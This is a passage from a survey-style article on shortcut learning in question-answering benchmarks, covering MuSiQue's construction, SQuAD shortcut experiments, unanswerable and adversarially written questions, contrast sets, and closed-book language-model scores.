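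This still matters for small current models. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 models answer the sub-questions of MuSiQue questions in order, putting each answer into the next sub-question. On two-step questions, the smallest model got 45% of final answers right and the largest got 65%. If both steps were equally reliable, p would be 0.67 and 0.81. Most errors arose at the final step, so the formula is only an approximation.

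### Building MuSiQue

HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote whole questions, and nobody could tell in advance which of them had shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues started from single-hop questions and joined them, which allowed them to test each link before using it:

1. Collect single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. Discard those that none of five strong models can answer even partly, since they are probably errors.
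2. Pair questions in which the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) goes with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
3. Blank out the linking name, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and have trained models try to answer from ten paragraphs. Discard the pair if they do well. Also discard it if models can answer the earlier question with no paragraph at all.
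4. Join the remaining pairs into questions of two, three or four steps.
5. Divide the questions so that no training question shares a single-hop question, an answer to one or a supporting paragraph with a test question.
6. Add distractors until each passage has 20 paragraphs. Choose them from the supporting paragraphs of other single-hop questions.
7. Pay crowd workers to turn each chain into one natural question.

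The result was 24,814 questions. One four-step question asks when Napoleon occupied the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died, but describes Marie Antoinette only as the woman who brought Louis XVI style to the court. The reader has to identify her, then her mother (Maria Theresa), then the city (Vienna), then the year (1805).

Step 3 targets HotpotQA's main fault, a last step that a reader can answer without the earlier one. The filter kept only 26.5% of the later questions in the pairs. Its thresholds were a compromise between removing shortcuts and keeping enough questions. When the team reapplied the filter to the finished validation set, using models trained on the final data, 79.0% of the later questions passed. About a fifth therefore still had a shortcut that a better-trained model could find.

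Like Sugawara's hard subsets, this filter relies on models' failures. It is less misleading because the models failed on questions with a name blanked out, so a question can pass the filter and still be easy for a model that is given the name.

### How much the construction helped

Trivedi and colleagues trained the same kinds of models on 20,000 questions from each of three datasets, including 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ho and colleagues' template-based dataset. The table gives answer F1.

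| Model or reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Single-paragraph model | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Passage only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The shortcuts are much less effective on MuSiQue, while people do nearly as well on it as on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. 2WikiMultiHopQA was designed to prevent single-paragraph answers, but it is almost as vulnerable to them as HotpotQA. A model that was not shown the question scored 50.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which suggests that its templated questions often ask for the same kind of fact about the same kind of article.

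However, every model scores lower on MuSiQue, including those that read the whole passage. The model used for the last row scored 47.3 on MuSiQue when it had all the paragraphs, so disconnected reasoning reached 80% of its ordinary score. The proportion is also 80% on 2WikiMultiHopQA (63.4 out of 79.5). MuSiQue reduced the score that shortcuts can reach, but by this measure it did not reduce their share of that model's score. The comparison is slightly unfair to MuSiQue, because a question with three or four supporting facts can count as disconnected in several ways.

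Results by number of steps are better evidence that doing the steps improves scores on MuSiQue. The team's best model split each question into sub-questions and answered them one at a time. It scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions, roughly the decline expected from p^k. A model that read the whole passage and answered at once scored near 42 whatever the number of steps, so the step-by-step model did better on two- and three-step questions. The flat score is the pattern a shortcut would produce, though it does not identify the shortcut.

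To see which parts of the procedure mattered, the team rebuilt the dataset with one part missing at a time.

| Version | Single-paragraph model | Passage only | Model with the full passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |
| No filter for skippable steps | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| No control of training-test overlap | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

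The last row is the most surprising. With an ordinary random split into training and test questions, a model that never received the question scored more than two thirds of the maximum F1. This happens because the longer questions are built by joining single-hop ones. The same single-hop question can appear in up to 100 longer questions, and the whole dataset has only 4,132 different final answers. A model trained on a paragraph and its answer can probably recognise the paragraph in the test and repeat the answer. The model with the full passage scored 87.3 on this version, which would have looked like excellent multi-hop reasoning without the other two columns.

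Without the filter, reading the whole passage raised scores by only 1.4 points over reading one paragraph, compared with about ten points in the finished dataset.

MuSiQue's choice of distractors removed another clue. A model that wasn't shown the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the supporting paragraphs in those datasets evidently look different from the distractors. In MuSiQue, every distractor is a supporting paragraph for some other question, and the same model scored 0.0. It would have scored 66.4 with distractors from all of Wikipedia.

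The team also released a stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, which pairs each question with a copy that lacks the paragraph needed for one step, and a model must identify which copy it can answer. On the test set, the single-paragraph model's F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best model's from 52.3 to 34.8. One researcher judged 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45, so some of the lost points are due to faulty labels.

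### The same probe on language models

Language models created a new problem for these measurements because they can often answer without the passage. *Hi-Q* (2026), which presents a method for refining search queries, includes a control experiment in which GPT-4o-mini received only the questions. Its F1 was 39.7 on HotpotQA, 28.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 21.7 on MuSiQue. The HotpotQA score is well above the 19.6 that a trained question-only model reached in the MuSiQue study.

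This makes the DiRe probe hard to interpret. Bhuiya and colleagues ran a version of it on Llama-2-13B, which had not been trained specifically for HotpotQA, by removing the supporting paragraph that leads to the answer. The model's F1 was 68.7 on ordinary questions and 44.2 on the altered ones. They concluded that language models exploit HotpotQA's shortcuts without being taught to. They may be right, but GPT-4o-mini scored almost 44.2 with no paragraphs at all, so some of Llama's correct answers may have come from its memory of Wikipedia. The probe cannot distinguish these from answers reached by disconnected reasoning. Llama's two scores also come from sets of different sizes, 4,174 and 5,000 questions.

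In another experiment, they gave the same model 1,000 HotpotQA questions and the two sub-questions that make up each one, without removing any text. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 was above 0.5.

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Whole question and both sub-questions right | 41.4% |
| Whole question right, at least one sub-question wrong | 10.7% |
| Whole question wrong, both sub-questions right | 25% |

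About a fifth of Llama-2's correct answers were to questions where it got at least one of the two sub-questions wrong. The figure was close to half for earlier models trained on HotpotQA, so Llama-2 seems to have skipped steps less often. But even when it could answer both sub-questions, it got the whole question wrong 38% of the time. On those questions, its HotpotQA score understates its ability to find information in the passage, though it correctly reflects a failure to combine that information.

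### Scores and written reasoning in 2026

Recent open models have little room left to improve on the ten-paragraph version of HotpotQA, but MuSiQue is still difficult for them. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, tested three such models and had them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, judged the answers and the reasoning. The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, the share of responses in which the passage supports every step and the steps lead to the answer.

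| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 94.9 / 91.9 | 96.4 / 96.0 | 65.9 / 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9 / 85.0 | 92.4 / 90.6 | 55.3 / 32.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 87.4 / 76.3 | 84.2 / 80.9 | 49.4 / 24.7 |

With extra training that rewarded reasoning consistent with the question, the evidence and the answer, Qwen3-32B reached 98.3% on HotpotQA and 84.4% on MuSiQue.

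These figures are accuracies on questions that Chu and colleagues had screened, so they are not comparable with the older F1 scores. Two people checked whether the passage supported only the reference answer, and 866 of the 1,300 sampled questions passed. The remaining third had some defect in the evidence or the answer. On unscreened data, such defects lower the score of a model that reads well.

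On MuSiQue, at least 23 of Qwen3-8B's 55 points came from responses whose written reasoning was faulty. This is limited evidence that the model skipped steps, because a faulty step may be a small slip on the way to the right answer, and models do not necessarily reach their answers by the reasoning they write down. In a human check of all 2,598 responses from the three models, only 28 of the 2,114 correct answers came with reasoning that pursued something else or did not lead to the answer given. Faulty steps along the way were more common.

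Researchers now build datasets to examine each reasoning step. *Omanic* (2026) contains 967 expert-reviewed four-step questions with all their intermediate answers, so a marker can see which step went wrong. For *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), researchers labelled the reasoning errors of six language models by hand on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. When they had a language model do the labelling, it agreed with people on only 50% to 75% of the labels, depending on the dataset and model. Large automatic counts of skipped steps are therefore less reliable than the final scores they are meant to explain.

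Scores are much lower when a system must search Wikipedia for its evidence. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a best F1 of 67.2 on HotpotQA and 51.9 on MuSiQue, both with GPT-4o. The system states what it expects to find at each step and checks every search result against that. The paper attributes about 76% of the system's MuSiQue failures to evidence that the search did not return, so the low score mostly reflects the quality of the search. The system also had to answer when it could not confirm the whole chain of evidence, and it was still right 41% of the time on HotpotQA and 19% on MuSiQue. An incomplete chain was thus enough for a right answer about twice as often on HotpotQA, which is consistent with the single-paragraph scores of 64.8 and 32.0.

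### Linking facts from memory

A separate line of research tests whether language models can link two facts without writing out the intermediate step. These tests supply no passage and require an immediate answer, so the model has to combine facts it learned in training. One question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate fact is 1984, but a model could guess the United States without using the year, because the country's name often appears near the actress's.

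*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when such direct associations were removed. It also describes evidence that some neurons store a direct link between the first and last item of a chain, so a model can answer without using the items in between.

Invented facts exclude these shortcuts, because no training text can connect them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required linking two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. Success in the mixed case is good evidence that the models linked the facts, since nobody had written about the combination. The failure with two invented facts may have more to do with how models store newly taught facts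 than with their ability to link them.

Newer models do considerably better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon, element 86, so a model that answers correctly is unlikely to be relying on a memorised association. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. An immediate correct answer to a two-step question therefore does not by itself show that a strong model skipped a step.

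## Why models learn shortcuts, and whether better data prevents them

MuSiQue's creators tried to remove shortcuts before any model trained on the data. Others have tried to repair single-passage benchmarks such as SQuAD, with mixed results. This is difficult partly because a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions does not learn equally from both. Between 2020 and 2022, three teams studied this by controlling which questions models trained on.

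### Paired questions with and without a shortcut

Most datasets do not record which questions have a shortcut. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore made two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD questions, one with a shortcut and one without. They built two datasets this way, one for each half of the context/type heuristic.

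The first dataset tests matching by answer type:

1. Take a question that starts with "who", "when" or "where".
2. Reword it by machine translation into German, then Chinese, then back into English. Discard it if more than a quarter of its content words still appear in the answer sentence.
3. For the challenging version, keep the whole passage.
4. For the shortcut version, delete every other sentence that mentions something of the right type.

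One question is when Luther graduated. The full passage gives the year he entered the University of Erfurt and the year he received his master's degree, so a reader has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version keeps only the year of the degree.

The second dataset tests word matching. Lai and colleagues chose questions that shared over 75% of their content words with the answer sentence, then reworded that sentence. The challenging passage contains only the reworded sentence, and the shortcut passage contains both the original and the reworded one. The rewording was sometimes poor, as when "defections" became "errors". The team checked 80 questions by hand and found 76 answerable. Of the 36 answerable challenging questions, 30 required recognising a paraphrase.

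"Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?" reports tests of BiDAF and BERT after training on sets in which 0% to 90% of the questions had shortcuts. On the dataset where the shortcut was matching the answer type, BiDAF's F1 on challenging questions, which had no shortcut, fell from 69 with no shortcut questions in training to 55 with 90%. Its score on shortcut questions hardly changed. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same pattern.

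The models gradually got worse at recognising paraphrases as the proportion of training questions with shortcuts rose, with no threshold at which they suddenly stopped learning to do so. The 70% figure comes from a single question, about Luther, which BiDAF got wrong once more than 70% of its training questions had shortcuts.

Two features of the design complicate the result. The training set had a fixed size of 6,306 questions, so at 90% shortcuts only about 630 of them were challenging. Some of the 14-point drop may come from having fewer paraphrases to learn from, rather than from the shortcut questions themselves. A model can also score well on the challenging questions by guessing between two names or dates of the right type. Lai and colleagues suspected this because models trained only on challenging questions still did much better on shortcut ones. They made a third dataset in which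 random people, times and places replaced the names, so that the question word no longer revealed the answer's type. The gap between shortcut and challenging questions then disappeared for models trained only on challenging questions, and it grew as the share of shortcut questions in training rose.

### Shortcuts come first in training

Lai and colleagues also measured how quickly BERT learned each kind of question. When it trained on 1,000 answer-type questions with shortcuts, it reached 90% F1 on them after 250 steps, but it needed 350 steps on the challenging versions. When the researchers blocked part of BERT's last layer, it could reach 91% on the shortcut questions with 96 of the layer's units, but needed 384 for the challenging ones.

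With mixed training data, scores on shortcut questions rose first. BiDAF learned most of them in about 300 steps. When 90% of the training questions had shortcuts, its score on challenging questions stayed roughly level for the next 800 steps. When 10% did, the gap between the two scores narrowed slightly after the early peak, and the score on challenging questions passed 60%.

The researchers propose that training adjusts a model in whatever direction most reduces its errors on the training set, and the shortcut reduces them quickly. If the shortcut already answers 90% of the questions, the few remaining errors have little effect on further training. The learning curves fit this explanation, but they do not rule out the simpler one that 630 challenging questions are too few.

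### Answers in the first sentence

A model can also learn where answers tend to be. In SQuAD, 32% of training answers are in the first sentence of the passage. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained three models on only the 28,263 questions with such answers and tested them on the ordinary development set. For comparison, they trained the same models on a random sample of the same size.

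| F1 | Random sample | First-sentence answers only |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 |

BERT scored 85.8 on development questions with answers in the first sentence, but only 12.1 on the others. Models like BERT answer by marking the positions where the answer starts and ends, and they had learned to mark positions near the start of the passage. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages restored BERT's score to 81.9.

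Ko and colleagues also found a repair that leaves the passages alone. During training, they added a bonus to the model's score for each position:

- training score = log p + g × b

Here p is the model's probability for that position, b is the share of training answers in the sentence containing that position (1 for the first sentence and 0 for the rest in this experiment), and g is a weight learned during training. The bonus already favours the first sentence, so the model gains little by learning to favour it too. Predictions at test time used p alone, without the bonus. The learned weight averaged 7.4, which multiplies the odds of a first-sentence position by more than 1,600, and BERT scored 81.6. With g fixed at 1, the odds rise less than threefold, and BERT scored only 42.2.

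The bonus worked less well on news articles. BERT scored an F1 of 28.0 after training only on NewsQA questions whose answers were in the first sentence. The bonus raised that to 44.5, compared with 69.9 for ordinary training on the full set. It also requires the experimenter to know the bias in advance.

Position bias does not explain high SQuAD scores, however. After training on all of SQuAD, BERT scored 88.7 on questions with first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others. The bias appears when the training answers are badly skewed, which SQuAD's are not. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) looks for a similar weakness in search models. It sorts 92,749 answerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 by how far into the passage the answer starts, to test whether these models miss passages whose answers come late.

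### Which shortcut models prefer

Most SQuAD questions allow several shortcuts at once. To find out which one models learn when all are available, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three:

- answer position: the answer is in the first sentence
- word matching: the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question
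- answer type: the passage contains only one name, date or other entity of the right type

Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that could be answered with any of three shortcuts (answer position, word matching and answer type), then tested them on questions where only one shortcut worked or none did. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models did best where only the position shortcut worked. They also did better where only word matching or only answer type worked than where no shortcut did, so they had learned a mixture of the three. RoBERTa did better than BERT on the questions with no shortcut. The two have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their earlier training on general text.

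A second measure gave mostly the same result. Shinoda and colleagues trained a model on growing portions of a dataset and added up, in bits, how badly it predicted the answers in each next portion. A lower total means the dataset is easier to learn. On Natural Questions, BERT's total was 6.3 thousand bits when only the position shortcut worked and about 12 thousand when only one of the other two shortcuts worked. The differences on SQuAD were smaller, and word matching was the easiest shortcut for RoBERTa to learn there.

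The team then varied the share of SQuAD training questions on which a given shortcut fails, keeping the total at 5,000. When the answer-position shortcut failed on 70% of the training questions, BERT scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails. Raising the share further lowered its score on questions where the shortcut works. For word matching and answer type, a gap between the two scores remained at almost every proportion.

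These thresholds fit Ko's results. The position shortcut fails on 68% of SQuAD's training questions, about the share that Shinoda and colleagues found sufficient. Word matching fails less often, since by Sugawara's count 76% of SQuAD answers are in the sentence that most resembles the question. For word matching and answer type, equal scores on the questions a shortcut solves and those it doesn't are a doubtful target, because some gap would remain even for a model that used no shortcut. For example, a question with several plausible dates in its passage is harder for any reader than one with a single date.

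On multiple-choice tests, models relied most on words in the options that correlate with right or wrong answers, such as "and" in RACE. In the first few hundred training steps, though, they relied more on word overlap between the option and the text. Models apparently take longer to learn a statistical quirk of one dataset than a general tendency to match words.

### Unanswerable questions

Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its passage, so a model only has to find the phrase that fits best, without checking whether the passage supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to remove this guarantee.

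"Know What You Don't Know: Unanswerable Questions for SQuAD" added questions designed to stop models from relying on word overlap and answer type. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, so that low word overlap would not reveal that it was unanswerable, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" cannot be answered from the paragraph, but the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a plausible wrong answer. The team showed workers the existing SQuAD questions for each paragraph so that the unanswerable questions would look like the answerable ones.

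"Know What You Don't Know" introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. The best system tested in the paper had an F1 of 85.8 on the original and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people score 89.5 and a program that always abstains scores 48.9. The paper also tested two automatic ways of making unanswerable questions, and the same kind of system scored much higher on data made with either one.

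| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best F1 on development articles |
|---|---|
| Questions about other paragraphs of the same article | 83.0 |
| SQuAD questions with words swapped by rule | 89.6 |
| Crowd workers (SQuAD 2.0) | 67.6 |

For both systems and people, about half the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers the workers had marked.

The new questions had their own regularities. In a sample of 100, workers had swapped a name, number or date in 21, used an antonym in 20 and added or removed a negation in nine, while seven were actually answerable. A model can learn to recognise such edits, as Sen and Saffari's model probably did with "n't". *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis by Yatskar, who found that many of the questions jumble names from the passage, rest on a false premise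 or ask for missing information, and that they are generally easy to detect. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), a BERT-based model trained on machine-generated unanswerable questions had reached a score of 83 on SQuAD 2.0 by 2019.

*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites work in which models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did poorly on text from other sources. It adds that models had surpassed people on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but still struggled with naturally occurring ones, which are unanswerable for other reasons. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions drawn from real questions in six languages. Some had been paired with an article that lacked the answer, and others were too vague to have one, so learning to spot an altered detail is little help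 with either.

### Questions written against a live model

Another fix is to show question writers when a shortcut works. In *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), a crowd worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and a model trained on SQuAD immediately answered the same question. If the model's F1 was above 40%, the worker had to try again. The study collected 12,000 questions with each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF with 59% of their questions and RoBERTa with 44%.

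This removed much of the literal matching. The passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of sampled SQuAD questions, but in only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF. The longest run of words shared by question and passage fell from an average of three to about two. The questions were also harder for people, whose F1 was 78.5 on the BiDAF set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. The team had already discarded test questions that none of three other workers could answer.

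Bartolo and colleagues trained new models on 10,000 questions of each kind to see whether the gains carried over. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores. The DROP and Natural Questions columns include only questions in SQuAD's format.

| Trained on | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
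| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Questions written to fool BiDAF, the weakest model, were the most useful for training. Training on them lowered RoBERTa's score on SQuAD by 2.8 points but raised it by 16 on DROP and four on Natural Questions. DROP's builders had also used BiDAF to reject easy questions, so part of that gain may come from the similarity between the two datasets. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa lowered its SQuAD score by nearly 11 points and didn't improve its score on Natural Questions.

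### Easy questions and one model's quirks

Critics of this method object that models need some easy questions to learn from. BiDAF is the best evidence for this. It scored 54.3 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but about 20 after training on any of the adversarial sets, and it did not even learn to answer the kind of question it had previously failed. BERT and RoBERTa, which learn much more about language before this training, had less of this problem. When Bartolo and colleagues added the full SQuAD training set to the questions written to make RoBERTa fail, RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD was 86.5, about the same as with SQuAD alone, and its F1 on the questions it had failed rose from 26.7 to 45.9. The loss on SQuAD in the table therefore came from leaving out ordinary questions.

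Lai's experiment suggests the opposite, since BiDAF learned to answer shortcut questions well when trained only on challenging ones. But those challenging questions were reworded SQuAD questions, and they were much more like the shortcut questions than the questions workers wrote to make a model fail were.

Another objection is that a test filtered against one model measures that model's peculiarities. The BERT set contains only questions that BERT failed to answer exactly. When Bartolo's team retrained BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, it got 19.7% of the development questions right, so nearly a fifth of them were not hard for BERT in general. After training on all the datasets combined, BERT also did slightly better than RoBERTa on the questions RoBERTa had originally got wrong (54.2 against 52.7), and RoBERTa did better on those BERT had got wrong. Still, questions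 that one model got wrong can be useful for training another. Training on the questions BiDAF had got wrong gave RoBERTa 39.9 on its own hardest set, almost as much as training on that set did.

Another weakness of Bartolo's comparison is that different workers wrote the SQuAD questions, several years earlier. To avoid this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (a similar model), or questions with no model present. Each group wrote five questions on each of the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the first two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

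The team then built training sets with the same number of questions per passage. For BERT's group, they made one set from the questions BERT answered incorrectly and another from a random sample of all the group's questions. The table gives RoBERTa's exact match score after training on 11,330 questions of each kind.

| Trained on | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: questions written without a model | Test: Natural Questions |
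|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| Random choice from the same writers | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Questions written without a model | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Asking people to write questions that fool a model barely lowered scores on Natural Questions, but keeping only the questions that succeeded lowered them by nearly ten points. This filtering raised scores by only about one point on the questions it was meant to help with.

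Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions usually improved three models' results on other adversarial sets, including Bartolo's, but usually hurt their results on 12 other datasets. The training questions were written against two strong models. These findings seem consistent with Bartolo's results on Natural Questions, which clearly improved only with questions written against the weak BiDAF model and were flat or slightly negative with questions written against strong models.

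### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) revised the test data and left the training data unchanged. Researchers who knew each dataset well, often its creators, made small changes to existing test questions so that the right answer changed. A contrast set is one original question and its altered versions. The team kept models out of the writing process because they thought that even seeing a model's answers would bias the questions towards its particular weaknesses.

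One Quoref passage describes an agent, Matt Helm, whose "assignment is to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets". The question is who is armed with the gadgets, and the answer is Helm. In an edited version of the passage, Helm must stop Tung-Tze "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", and the answer becomes Tung-Tze. The names, the question and nearly all the words are the same, so a model that picks the person mentioned most often will get at least one version wrong.

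For each of four reading benchmarks, the table shows the scores of a leading model of the time. Scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ. The last model column gives the share of sets in which the model got every version right.

| Dataset | Model, original test | Model, edited questions | Model, whole set right | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
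| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | not tested | not tested |

People lost three points on ROPES while the model lost 15, so added difficulty does not explain most of the model's drop. On Quoref, people lost nearly seven points, so added difficulty could explain up to half of the model's loss. Each ROPES set has one edited version. If the model's success on the original were unrelated to its success on the edited version, it would get both right about 15.5% of the time (0.477 × 0.325). It got both right 17.6% of the time, so its correct answers on the original ROPES test are weak evidence that it understood the passage.

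On DROP, some edits made questions harder by adding a calculation step, but the model scored higher on those (67.5 F1) than on edits that only changed the order of events (47.3). In the original data, questions about which event came first usually list the events in passage order, and the reordering edits break that pattern. The reordered questions need no more reasoning than the originals, so the lower score on them is good evidence of a shortcut.

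Contrast sets can introduce regularities too, because a few experts choose the edits and tend to repeat them. A model trained on such edits could learn the pattern, which is one reason Gardner and colleagues did not supply any for training. They also note that the method can only reveal failures, since a model that passes might fail on an edit nobody thought of. The work takes only one to three minutes per question for most datasets, but the practice was slow to spread. The 2022 survey by Ho and colleagues still listed a lack of public challenge sets as one of its two main concerns about reading comprehension.

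Gardner's sets are only for testing, so they cannot show whether training on edited questions improves reading elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, workers edited existing documents so that a different label became correct, and models trained on the edited documents did better on text from other sources.

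## Language models that answer without reading the passage

Harder distractors and questions written against a live model change the text a model must process, but they do much less to prevent answers drawn from its training data. Language models can answer many questions this way because they are trained on huge amounts of internet text, including Wikipedia, the source of the passages in SQuAD, HotpotQA and many other benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, they can also work out the correct answer from the options alone.

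### Closed-book scores

Closed-book scores can be compared with the 4.0 F1 that Kaushik and Lipton's question-only model scored on SQuAD in 2018. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, gave SQuAD questions without passages to nanochat, a family of small language models whose training text is public. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *REPLIQA*, did the same with larger models on TriviaQA. The table gives exact match scores with and without the text.

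| Model | Questions | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| QANet (2018) | SQuAD | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| nanochat, 1.9 billion parameters | SQuAD, answers found in training text | 11.4 | 67.2 |
| nanochat, 2.2 billion parameters | SQuAD, answers found in training text | 16.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 33.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | TriviaQA | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 86.4 | 76.9 |

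The nanochat rows cover only the 71% of SQuAD questions whose answers Gu and colleagues found in the training text. On the rest, the 1.9-billion-parameter model got 1.5% right without a passage, so its score on all of SQuAD is about 8.5% (0.71 × 11.4 + 0.29 × 1.5), or 14 times QANet's.

The comparison is unequal, however. QANet is a span model, which can only select words from the text it receives, so it had to find the answer in Kaushik and Lipton's passage of random words. A language model writes its own answer and can use anything it learned in training. Nanochat also trained on far more text, a collection of 97 million web documents, while QANet learned the task from SQuAD's training questions.

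The scoring differs too. Gu and colleagues counted an answer as a match if it contained the reference answer anywhere, which is more lenient than SQuAD's official script. When they had a second language model judge the answers, the 2.2-billion-parameter model's closed-book score rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. Strict scoring can understate closed-book performance by much more than that. Without the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the reference exactly on only 8.2% of TriviaQA questions, but its answers contained 82.9% of the reference words. Most of its answers were correct, but it wrote them as sentences, which don't exactly match a short reference answer.

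QANet's low score was evidence that the wording of SQuAD's questions gave away little to that model, while a closed-book score is mainly evidence about the model being tested. Once language models had learned the answers, a right answer became weaker evidence of reading, though the questions themselves were no worse.

The gap between a model's scores with and without the passage indicates how much the passage helped. The larger nanochat model answered 72.1% of its SQuAD questions correctly with the passage and 16.7% without it, so the passage made the difference on at least 55% of the questions. GPT-4o did better on TriviaQA without the documents, so the same subtraction gives no such minimum. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the documents contained distracting information. Some documents also lack the answer, and Min's team found this for 12% of its TriviaQA sample. The prompt told the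 models to decline when they had no useful information, so GPT-4o may have declined some questions that it could have answered from memory.

### Facts and test questions in the training text

To find out which SQuAD answers nanochat could have learned, Gu and colleagues searched its training text in three steps:

1. For each of the 10,570 development questions, retrieve the 100 training documents that best match it.
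2. Keep the documents that contain the reference answer. At least one did for 78.9% of the questions.
3. Have a language model read the text around the answer and judge whether it really answers the question. This left 70.9%.

The third step matters because an answer such as "Paris" turns up in many documents that have nothing to do with the question. The models did better when more documents contained the answer. Without a passage, they were more than twice as accurate on answers found in more than 50 documents as on answers found in one to five.

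Supplying the passage weakened this dependence but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues concluded that remembered and supplied knowledge complement each other. A possible alternative explanation is that facts repeated across the web tend to have familiar names as answers, which are easier to pick out of a paragraph even for a reader who has forgotten the fact.

They also tried replacing SQuAD's paragraph with a 200-word extract from a training document that contained the answer. The 2.2-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% with the extract and 72.1% with the original paragraph. Some of the extracts may not actually have answered the question. But SQuAD's question writers worked from the original paragraph, and the wording they took from it probably helps the model find the answer there.

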